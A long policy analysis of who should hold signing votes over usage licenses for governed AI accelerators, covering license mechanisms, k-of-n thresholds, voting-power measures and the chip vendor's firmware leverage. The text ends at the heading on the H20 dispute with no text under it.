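# Who should hold approval votes over AI chip licenses

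## What a usage license for an AI chip is and who could sign it

AI accelerators are processors designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. A few companies design and make nearly all of them, with the US company Nvidia far ahead, and governments now treat chip sales as a way to influence who can build advanced AI. A usage license would extend that influence beyond the sale. It is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of computation. A governed chip is an accelerator built or updated to run only with a valid usage license. Researchers mostly call usage licenses "operating licenses" or "offline licenses", the latter because the chip can check them without a network connection.

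Whoever holds the signing key, the secret number used to produce signatures the chip will accept, decides whether the chip runs. One body could hold the key, or the chip could require signatures from several bodies, such as any three out of five. Someone would then have to decide which bodies can sign and how many signatures are enough. A body whose signature counts is an approver, and a set of approvers large enough to let the chip run is a quorum.

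### Usage licenses and export licenses

An export license is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad. It legally binds the seller and the buyer but has no effect on the hardware, so the chip works equally well if the buyer breaks the terms.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, as a major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to provide restricted advanced chips to China. These are only allegations. But suppose, for illustration, that every chip reached Singapore lawfully and that Megaspeed then gave users excluded by US rules access to some of them. The export license would have had no further effect after delivery.

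US law now covers part of this gap through a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a data center operator may need a license to start using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But an operator who ignores this requirement still has a working data center until an investigator finds out and the authorities act.

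If the approvers stopped signing licenses, governed chips would stop working once their current licenses ran out, wherever they were. The approvers would still have to learn of the misuse first, since the licensing mechanism detects very little by itself. At most, it forces a smuggler to lie on an application. Its main contribution is a penalty that takes effect without anyone having to enter the building.

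*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats operating licenses and export licenses as unrelated. Technically they are, but a government could link them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested loading exported chips with an early operating license tied to the terms of the export license, as an extra precaution where diversion is likely.

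### The mechanism, step by step

The simplest full design comes from the researcher James Petrie. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, wanted something that a vendor could deliver as an update to existing chips. It works like this:

1. Each approver generates a pair of keys. It keeps the signing key secret, and the matching public key goes into the chip's firmware, the low-level software that the chip loads at start-up. The chip maker's own signature on the firmware protects the public key from tampering (and gives the chip maker a good deal of say over whose keys count).
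2. The chip's owner collects the device numbers of its chips and applies for licenses. Email would do.
3. The approvers sign a small file. It contains the device number, a license number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, that comes to a little under eight days of running.
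4. The chip checks that the device number is its own, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature matches the stored public key.
5. If everything passes, the chip records the license number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
6. The meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation.

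This version has no expiry date, so the license lapses when the allowance runs out. Other designs include both a computation budget and an expiry, such as the license assumed in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing AI agents. The chip also doesn't have to stop completely when its license lapses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which chips drop to 1% of their computational performance. O'Gara and colleagues also consider throttling only one function, such as memory transfers.

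A known weakness of the firmware version is that someone with the chip in a laboratory may be able to defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic and requiring its own authorization. A circuit takes under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a data center accelerator with 80 billion transistors. The public keys are built into the wiring. Each circuit generates a new random number, and the approvers sign a license valid only for that number, so old licenses no longer work. The allowance resets to zero every time the chip is powered on.

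### Revocation by expiry

Approvers cannot rely on a "stop" message to shut down a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and can block the message. The chip may also be in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. So in every serious design, the chip stops unless it hears from the approvers, who revoke permission by declining to renew it.

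Approvers cannot stop an owner's chips immediately, because the owner can keep using the licenses it already has. A hypothetical owner that receives monthly licenses and has three unused ones when the approvers turn against it could run its chips for up to four more months. To limit such stockpiling, Petrie (2024) suggests that regulators require proof from the chip that it has used up its old licenses before they issue new ones.

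Shorter licenses let approvers revoke access faster, but they also make the owner more dependent on the approvers being available, reachable and solvent. In the 2025 design, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection or, in an emergency, to carry the messages on a physical storage device. In the worst case he lists, someone destroys every copy of the signing keys and the chips permanently stop working.

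The other consequence is political. An approver can easily withhold its signature and deny doing so on purpose, because the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost network connection. The number of approvers that must withhold their signatures to stop a chip depends on the threshold, which is the number of signatures the chip requires.

### Licenses and rulesets

Approvers might also vote on a governed chip's ruleset, meaning the conditions the chip enforces on every user, such as a cap on the computation that may go into any one model. A usage license, by contrast, goes to one device or one user.

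Petrie and colleagues, who propose putting a separate "guarantee processor" and the AI chip together in a tamper-proof enclosure, see the difference between rulesets and licenses mainly as one of power. A ruleset is generally the same for everyone, so whoever writes it cannot easily aim it at one company or country, as a license issuer can. Licenses exist because they allow a response to conduct that the chip cannot observe, such as a failed audit, but the power to single out a target also makes the license vote more dangerous to hand to a rival than the ruleset vote. Rulesets can expire too. In their scheme, the chip might need a firmware update about every three months and block itself without one.

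To limit the issuer's power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset, which defines the computation a chip always allows, even without a license. They compare it to a bill of rights. It might permit any work on clusters too small to be dangerous, or particular models that the authorities have signed as safe. Most chips that only run finished models could then operate indefinitely without a license, and only developers would need to apply. However, nobody can force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it may stay open for the life of the chip.

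### The four candidates

Four kinds of body come up as possible approvers, and each already controls something.

- The chip vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip, normally signs its firmware and so decides what software the chip will load. Petrie's 2024 paper advises against letting vendors make license decisions, because a company that fears bad publicity from refusals has a conflict of interest. It could still distribute licenses that others have approved.
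- The exporting state, whose export law governs the sale, can refuse the shipment or attach conditions to it. Its hold is strong before delivery and much weaker afterwards.
- The hosting state, on whose territory the chip sits, has the police, the courts and the power supply. It can shut down a data center without any cryptography. What it cannot do without a signing key is keep governed chips running when the other approvers object.
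- An international agency would have whatever mandate a treaty gave it, and at present no such treaty exists. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would place any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s under monitoring.

Verification strength and national sovereignty are two useful measures for comparing arrangements of these bodies. Verification strength is how confidently other parties can know that chips run only on the agreed terms and that breaches end in loss of the license. National sovereignty here means a state's power to decide for itself whether and how chips on its territory run. A state that can sign licenses for the chips it hosts on its own keeps this power, but outsiders learn almost nothing from a valid license. Requiring foreign signatures gives outsiders more confidence, but the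 state no longer makes the final decision about those chips.

A baseline ruleset gives some freedom back to the hosting state, and it weakens verification only slightly if the permitted computations are so small that a bad actor could get the same capacity from ungoverned chips.

The literature has worked much harder on technical feasibility than on politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements on technical feasibility only, leaving sovereignty aside. Three of the eight include firmware-based licensing, and four require an authority's approval before a training run. Only one, by Harack and colleagues, has both. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept.

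### From one signer to several

The early papers assumed a single issuer. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, asked for ideas on technical mechanisms to support them. In January 2024 the CNAS report described a license that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp worked out offline licensing the same year and broke it into licenses, meters and throttling actions. Petrie then produced his minimal design, which briefly suggests several signers as a defense against theft. A thief who stole one regulator's key could issue licenses at will, so the chip could require signatures from, say, two thirds of a list of regulators.

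By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had written that a license might need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them, and they gave international accountability as the reason for the stricter versions. The later papers mostly don't say who the signers should be. Petrie's 2025 paper puts the question out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options. O'Gara and colleagues list it as an open problem and class it as primarily a policy question. *Resourced Authority*, from August 2026, calls the license signing key the "locus of governance authority". This is right, and it is why the choice of signers deserves more attention than it has had.

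### How much of this exists

Commercial feature licensing has existed for years. The usual example is Intel On Demand, which Intel offered on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors as either a one-time activation or a metered pay-per-use service. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, a guide for server administrators, describes how to look up the processor's identification number, download an activation key and upload it to the machine. A usage license for an AI chip would rely on a similar mechanism, but Intel was selling optional features to willing customers, and the processor ran without them. The lock on a governed AI chip would have to withstand an owner with strong reasons to break it.

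Intel also seems to have ended On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a report that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and took down most of the documentation. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the Xeon 6 line lacks the feature. Customers had resented paying to unlock circuits in processors they had already bought. In April 2026, Ansari repeated RAND's comparison with a "commercially viable" Intel product, but that description is out of date.

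There is less to report on AI accelerators. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, based on security features that Nvidia's documents attribute to the H100. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build the hardened version. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms still classes hardware off-switches as needing research and development, which he defines as plausible but without working prototypes. He gives approval by several parties his lowest grade, "speculative". He found no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what happens when one fails to respond.

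Legislation is moving faster than the engineering, but toward a more modest goal. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on where advanced chips are, through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package, which both chambers still had to pass. Knowing a chip's location would help any future approver decide whether to renew its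 license. But the bill's location checks do not themselves involve a usage license, so a chip found in the wrong country would keep working.

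## How a voting threshold decides who can approve and who can block

Under a "k-of-n" rule, any k of the n approvers can approve a decision by signing, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing. For example, if an inspector finds a governed chip in a country where it shouldn't be, n − k + 1 approvers must refuse to renew its license before the chip stops working. Approvers also vote on decisions other than renewals, and a threshold that suits one decision may suit another badly.

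### Five decisions

The approvers of a governed chip have five things to decide:

- whether to issue a first license, usually when they know little about the owner;
- whether to renew a license, by which time the owner has a record and probably a business that depends on the chip;
- whether to end a license before it runs out;
- whether to change the ruleset, which affects every owner at once;
- whether to add or remove an approver, or change a threshold.

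Wrongly issuing a first license may give computing power to someone dangerous, while wrongly refusing a renewal shuts down a working data center. Approvers could therefore make a license harder to get than to keep. The model in *Resourced Authority* does this for AI agents. An agent can start only if support exceeds opposition by a set margin, but a smaller margin is enough at each renewal. An agent that loses its license has to meet the larger margin again. The paper describes the gap between the two margins as "safety-tilted", which is true of starting, but the smaller margin favors the operator when approvers are deciding whether to stop an agent.

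A governed chip can only count signatures in favor. It can't weigh them against objections, because its owner delivers its messages and would leave the objections out. Objections can be counted only outside the chip, and then every party has to trust whoever keeps the tally.

Separate thresholds for first licenses and renewals also require a record of which chips already have a license. Petrie's 2024 firmware design stores the number of the last license on the chip, so the chip could apply the right threshold. His 2025 design starts from zero whenever the chip powers on, so the approvers would have to keep the record. Either way, the approvers need a deadline after which a lapsed license can no longer be renewed. Without one, a small group could use the lower renewal threshold to revive a chip that the others shut down a year ago.

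A chip stops only when its license runs out, so a vote to end a license early can serve only as a legal order to the owner or a warning that the license won't be renewed. To be able to cut off a chip within a week whatever the owner does, approvers have to issue licenses that last no more than a week.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest matching the threshold for a ruleset change to the size of the change. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within a range that everyone accepted beforehand. They also show how a ruleset vote depends on the renewal vote. Owners can decline to install an update, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each license state the oldest firmware version it will work with. A chip with outdated rules then stops when its current license runs out.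 A majority for new rules therefore achieves little if it can't also get that condition into the licenses.

Changing the approvers or the thresholds should be at least as hard as the hardest of the other decisions. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change which parties approve later updates and how many votes those updates need. Any group able to pass such an update could add friendly approvers or lower the threshold, and so give itself all the other powers.

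### Approving and blocking

Suppose a license needs k signatures, and r of the n approvers refuse to sign. The remaining n - r can still approve it if n - r is at least k, so approval fails once r reaches n - k + 1. Any k approvers can therefore approve a license, and any n - k + 1 (the blocking share) can block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each extra signature a rule requires reduces the number of refusals needed to block by one.

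Because revoking a license means not renewing it, approvers can't choose the renewal rule and the revocation rule separately. If they decide that renewal takes three signatures out of four, they have also decided that any two of them can shut the chip down. With four approvers the options are:

| Rule | Approvers who must sign to renew | Approvers who must refuse to revoke | Approvers who can be absent without stopping the chip |
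|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2-of-4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-of-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the chip vendor, the exporting state, the hosting state and an international agency each hold one vote. Under a 1-of-4 threshold, the hosting state can license its own chips indefinitely, and a valid license shows only that at least one of the four approved it. Under a 4-of-4 threshold, a valid license shows that all four approved it, but any one of them, including a private company, can shut down every chip by withholding approval.

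When the rule requires more than one approval but not all of them, what an outsider can infer from a license depends on which approvers it trusts. Suppose a foreign government trusts the exporting state and the agency but not the vendor or the hosting state. Under a 3-of-4 rule, every valid license has at least one signature it trusts, because the vendor and the hosting state can supply only two. Under a 2-of-4 rule, those two could have issued the license by themselves. In general, under a k-of-n rule, an outsider can infer from a running chip that someone it trusts approved the license only if the approvers it trusts could together have blocked it, which takes at least n - k + 1 of them.

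The 2-of-4 rule has a further problem when approvers use it for rulesets. One pair could sign strict rules and the other pair permissive ones, and chips would accept both. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) calls a voting rule "proper" if approval takes more than half of the total votes. Any two groups large enough to approve then share at least one member, so two contradictory rulesets can pass only if some approver signs both. Under 3-of-4, at least two approvers would have to sign both.

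A state needs n - k + 1 votes to block new rules alone, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required to pass them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a figure one lower, stating in an appendix that a major state needs "at least n-k votes." With ten votes and a threshold of seven, n - k is three, which is the most votes that can be withheld without blocking the rules. If a state with three votes refuses, the other seven can still pass the rules, but if it has four votes, only six remain and the rules fail.

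The error doesn't affect Aarne and Petrie's argument that major states will insist on enough votes to protect themselves from the rest. But a government that relied on that formula and bargained for three votes would not have the veto it expected.

Adding or removing approvers changes how many it takes to block, even if the number of required signatures stays the same. Under a 3-of-4 rule, two approvers can block. If a fifth joins and the rule still requires three signatures, blocking takes three. If one of the original four leaves instead, the rule becomes 3-of-3 and each remaining approver has a veto. Writing the threshold as a fraction helps only partly, because the number of signatures has to be rounded up. At two thirds, four approvers need three signatures, and five or six need four. Two refusals are enough to block with four or five approvers, but with six it takes three.

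### Unequal votes and compulsory seats

Approvers can hold different numbers of votes. In this weighted system, approval requires a set total, the quota, and a chip could add up votes instead of counting signatures. If the votes are whole numbers, the blocking share is the total number of votes minus the quota, plus one, so the ten-vote example works the same way whether ten approvers hold the votes or three do. Aarne and Petrie mention unequal votes as an option for states, and think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote too.

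Another option is a compulsory seat, held by a named body that must sign every license. Suppose a license needs the hosting state plus any two of the other three approvers. Of the 16 possible groups of approvers, counting the empty one, only four can issue a license. These are the hosting state with each of the three possible pairs, and all four approvers together. The hosting state can block a license alone, and so can any two of the others. The chip doesn't need special logic for this, since giving the hosting state two votes and the others one each, and requiring four votes for a license, has the same effect.

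An approver with a compulsory seat can block a license but cannot approve one alone. Giving such a seat to the hosting state has little effect on the other approvers, because that state can already cut off the chips' electricity. Giving one to the exporting state would affect the hosting state much more, because the exporting state would gain a power over delivered chips that it otherwise lacks.

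Making one approver compulsory has a drawback for everyone, because nobody can stand in for it. Under a plain 3-of-4 threshold, chips keep running if one approver loses its signing key. If the compulsory approver loses its key, all the chips stop as their licenses run out, unless the chips accept a replacement key without the old one's signature.

### Votes without influence

When approvers have unequal votes, the number of votes one holds can be a poor guide to its influence. The usual way to check is the Banzhaf index, which is based on how often a voter is critical, meaning that its departure would turn a winning group into a losing one. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) defines the index as the probability that a voter is critical if all groups of voters are equally likely. To compare voters, one can divide the number of times each is critical by the total for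 all voters.

In a hypothetical case, the vendor, the exporting state and the agency have three votes each, and the hosting state has one. A simple majority of the ten votes is six. Any two of the larger approvers reach six without the hosting state, and one of them together with the hosting state has only four, so the hosting state's vote never changes the result. If the quota rises to seven, two large approvers are one vote short, and the hosting state can supply that vote.

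| Approver | Votes | Times critical with a quota of 6 | Times critical with a quota of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Exporting state | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| International agency | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Hosting state | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With a quota of six, the hosting state has a tenth of the votes but a Banzhaf share of zero. Raising the quota to seven, with the same votes, gives it a quarter of the influence, as much as approvers with three times its votes, because approval then takes any three of the four approvers. A hosting state negotiating over its seat should therefore ask about the quota before it asks for more votes.

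Game theorists call a voter whose vote can never change the outcome a dummy. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) requires any sensible measure to give a dummy no power and to leave everyone else's power unchanged when one is added, since a dummy is in effect not a player. Some voters come close, and *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) calls the non-permanent members of the UN Security Council "almost dummies." A state that accepted a dummy seat over its own chips would give up control of them in return for a vote that could never affect the decision.

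Milder distortions are common. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* gives an example with four voters who have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of 6. The largest voter has 40% of the votes and five twelfths of the power, about 42%. But the voters with three votes and two votes each have three twelfths of the power, so the third vote adds no power.

Large differences in size can matter far more. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a paper on the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, includes a case in which one member holds 20% of the votes and the threshold is half. As more small members share the other 80%, the large member's Banzhaf share approaches 100%. The small members' votes tend to split about evenly, so the large member nearly always settles the outcome. A chip agency with one dominant state and many small ones could end up in the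 same position unless the small states voted as a bloc.

The Banzhaf index treats every group of approvers as equally likely, but a hosting state won't vote at random on its own data centers. It also gives equal approvers equal shares whatever the threshold, so each of four approvers gets 25% whether a license needs one approval or all four. And it doesn't separate the power to approve from the power to block. In the example with the compulsory seat, the hosting state has a 40% share and the others have 20% each, but the state's whole advantage is that it can block a license alone. The index is good for finding seats that are worth less than they look. For other purposes, an approver learns more from knowing how many others it needs to approve a license and how many it needs to block one.

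### License lifetime and the number of votes

The voting threshold sets how many approvers must act on each license, and approvers must act more often if licenses are shorter-lived. O'Gara and colleagues don't specify how much computation each license should allow.

If approvers license 100,000 governed chips one by one every month, they issue 1.2 million licenses a year, which requires at least 3.6 million signatures under a 3-of-4 threshold. Computers can easily produce that many signatures, but people can't make that many decisions. At one minute per license, an approver that looked at every application would need 20,000 working hours a year, or about ten full-time staff, and a minute is not long enough to discover much. In practice the approvers would sign whatever came in. The 1.2 million figure is a minimum, because each restart uses up another license in both of Petrie's designs.

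With 90-day licenses the total drops to about 400,000 a year, but exposure increases. Exposure is the time a chip can keep running after the approvers decide to stop licensing its owner. In the worst case they find the misuse just after a renewal, and exposure rises from 30 days to 90. If they find it at a random moment, the average rises from 15 days to 45.

Those extra weeks allow a lot of computation. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. If each of the 100,000 chips manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, together they would reach 10^26 in about 29 days. After the approvers change their minds, the owner would have time for about one such run under a monthly license and three under a 90-day license.

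Batching approvals eases this trade-off. One vote can cover a whole data center, and the approvers' computers then sign a separate license for each chip. Alternatively, the approvers could sign one list of device numbers, and each chip would check that its own number is on it. If the 100,000 chips sit in 20 data centers of 5,000, monthly renewal takes 240 votes a year. Weekly renewal takes 1,040 but cuts the worst-case exposure to seven days. A small office could handle either schedule with some care.

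Some form of batching is unavoidable in Petrie's 2025 design, where every security circuit on a chip needs its own license. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day, which comes to 2 billion licenses a day and about 3.65 trillion over five years. (His footnote gives 36 trillion, ten times too many, but the slip only makes his security estimate more cautious.)

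Batching makes approvers' decisions less precise. If they suspect 200 of the 5,000 chips in a data center, they have to renew all 5,000, refuse all 5,000, or split the batch and go back to deciding case by case. They may hesitate to carry out a threat to shut down an entire data center over a few chips. Large batches also make the number of approvers needed to block a license more important, because under a 3-of-4 threshold two approvers can stop 5,000 chips by ignoring one request.

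Physical limits also constrain license lifetimes, even with batching. In the 2024 firmware design, recording each license securely may use up permanent memory on the chip, and Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license takes one bit, 60 spare bits would last five years with monthly licenses but only about 14 months with weekly ones. Many operators of sensitive data centers also keep their chips off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing in licenses through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. This works for the 2024 design but not for the 2025 design, which requires each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to get a license.

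When licenses are short, the harm from an outage depends on the threshold. With weekly licenses and a 4-of-4 rule, one approver that goes offline for longer than a week stops every chip. Under 3-of-4, two approvers would have to be offline at the same time, and under 2-of-4, three would. Approvers could guard against outages by issuing each license a week early, but each week of margin lets chips run a week longer after approvers stop renewing their licenses.

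## The chip vendor as a voter

The chip vendor could begin issuing usage licenses sooner than any other candidate because it designs the part of the chip that would check them, signs the chip's firmware and keeps records of the devices it has made. That makes the vendor hard to leave out, but it doesn't necessarily need a vote, since it could do the technical work on licenses that other bodies approve. However, signing the firmware gives the vendor power over the chips even without a vote.

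### What the vendor brings

In CNAS's 2024 design, every high-performance data center chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if the chip needed an operating license and didn't have a current one. The license key would come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", which suggests that the choice between them matters little.

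A follow-up, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), calls firms such as Nvidia, Intel and AMD "uniquely positioned" to develop these mechanisms because they have the engineers and the core technology. It adds that expiring licenses would push owners to install security patches, which the vendor usually has to write for a proprietary chip. These are good reasons to involve vendors, but they don't bear on who should decide whether a chip runs.

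Later proposals mostly take the licensing decision away from the chip vendor. Petrie's 2024 paper gave it to regulators and left the vendor to distribute licenses. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne still mentioned, as a simple option for existing chips, firmware that needs occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. They suggested that rule updates in their full design require approval by k of n parties, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions.

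The vendor's records would help any approver. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, explains that Nvidia installs a digital certificate in each data center chip during manufacture. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the chip's certificate and sends them to Nvidia's server. The signed readings help show whether the chip is still in the data center named on its export license.

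Nvidia knows less about who ends up with a chip. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, put them in a data center there for inspectors to see, then sent them on to China. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. By 3 December, CafeF was running headlines about his admission that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Those chips may not have been Megaspeed's, but another approver would have had to trust the vendor's count.

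Nvidia has also shown how quickly a vendor can act. In July, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that the company had cut the list, sent out inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine. In November, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to join Fleet Intelligence for official partner status. On 30 November it extended the requirement to specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to their sites. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, still hadn't become law in early December 2026.

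However, Nvidia did all this under pressure from Washington. It had introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and left it voluntary for most of a year. The other approvers could probably count on the vendor to act quickly only when its own government wanted the same thing.

### The firmware key as a hidden vote

Chips with Secure Boot run only firmware signed by the vendor. This stops a chip's owner from bypassing the license check by loading modified firmware. But if the vendor alone can sign firmware, it can sign a version that accepts different approvers, lowers the approval threshold or skips the check.

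In the example with four approvers and a 3-of-4 threshold, five of the 16 possible groups can, on paper, keep a chip running. If the vendor can replace the check, the number rises to nine, because any group that includes the vendor can then keep a chip running, even the vendor alone. The vendor keeps this power over any chip even if it gives up its seat and the others adopt a 2-of-3 rule.

The vendor can use this kind of override to loosen restrictions, but can't easily use it to shut down a chip. The owner has to install the new firmware, and won't willingly install firmware that adds a restriction. The vendor can also delay stricter rules, because chips can't enforce a new ruleset until the vendor signs the firmware that contains it, even if the approvers have agreed on the rules. So a vendor with no seat among the approvers can still approve any license alone and veto any new ruleset that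 needs its firmware.

Many chips also have rollback protection, which makes them refuse firmware with a version number below a stored value. If a vendor gave its permissive version a high number, the approvers couldn't restore the old one and would need the vendor to sign a replacement.

The approvers also might not find out in time that the vendor had signed permissive firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a party signed an update by producing the signature. Proving that it did not sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key. Even an honest vendor would struggle to show that it has no permissive firmware in reserve.

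Petrie and Aarne's main remedy is to put the rules on a separate guarantee processor. The processor would be small and simple, and its designers could publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. In their preferred arrangement, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a part that this processor controls, so enforcement doesn't rely on the accelerator's own firmware.

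The guarantee processor would accept a firmware update only if it had signatures from a required number of signers, k. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the device computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes. It checks each signature on that hash against a stored list of authorized signers, ignores repeat signatures from the same signer and accepts the update once it has counted k. The chip vendor therefore has one vote only if it is on the list.

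The processor's location affects both its security and how soon it can be deployed. Petrie and Aarne consider running its logic on an existing network card, such as Nvidia's ConnectX, to speed up deployment. But if Nvidia alone signs the card's firmware, it can override the approvers again. Using another company's card avoids this problem, and Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia's NVL72 server systems. Building the processor into the accelerator would be more secure but would need the vendor's help. They estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the vendor's work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

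Petrie's 2025 off-switch design builds the approvers' public keys into the chip's wiring, so the vendor can't change them with a firmware update. The vendor could still put in the wrong keys during design unless the other approvers inspect the chip.

### Commercial interests

Petrie objected that vendors deciding on licenses would fear bad publicity from refusals. They also have sales to lose. Eastland reports that Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China but made $2.4 billion there from less-advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. A Reuters article in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, puts Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers near zero, citing an August company statement. The two figures may cover different products. Senator Jim Banks has accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists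 to fight his Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies first claim on AI chips before any went to China.

A vendor will tend to approve first licenses, since a refusal may lose it the order. At renewal it may prefer to refuse, because the customer has already paid and might buy new chips if the old ones stop. The vendor could also pressure customers that buy parts from its competitors. This is conjecture, since no vendor issues usage licenses for AI accelerators. But Nvidia already rewards official partners with preferred access to scarce chips, and control over renewals would add to that leverage.

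### Orders from the home government

The US government has ordered Nvidia, a US company, to stop selling its top AI chips to China, according to a 2022 Reuters report cited by CNAS. Such orders are based on export law, which, according to The Standard, gives the Commerce Department broad authority to block or allow advanced chip exports without consulting Congress.

It is less clear whether that authority would let the department tell a vendor to withhold a usage license, because the chip is already abroad. The department might argue that sending a signed license to a foreign chip is itself an export. In its November 2026 rule on supplying computing power to Chinese companies, it already claims some control over how operators use delivered chips. But Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over Chinese firms' rental of computing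 power overseas, which suggests that some lawmakers think its present powers fall short.

Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. The bill could provide a more direct legal basis if Congress made the vendor the issuer of the licenses, because a US law would then govern the vendor's signature wherever the chip was.

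The government may not need a formal order, since Nvidia imposed its tracking requirements before any law required them. Huang now calls US national security one of Nvidia's "core priorities", and CafeF reports that Commerce Department inspectors can use Fleet Intelligence to check where chips are. Still, Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, notes no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation.

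Other governments would nevertheless have to plan for a vendor that votes as its home state tells it to. In the four-approver example, the exporting state would then control two votes:

| Threshold | Can the exporting state approve alone? | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-4 | Yes | No |
| 2-of-4 | Yes | No |
| 3-of-4 | No | Yes |
| 4-of-4 | No | Yes |

If the exporting state can direct the chip vendor's vote, it controls two of the four votes and can either approve or block a license alone, whatever the threshold. Removing the vendor's vote and requiring two of the remaining three prevents this. If the vendor keeps its vote, the same protection takes at least five votes, for example a 3-of-5 rule with a fifth approver independent of both the vendor and the exporting state.

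### The dispute over the H20

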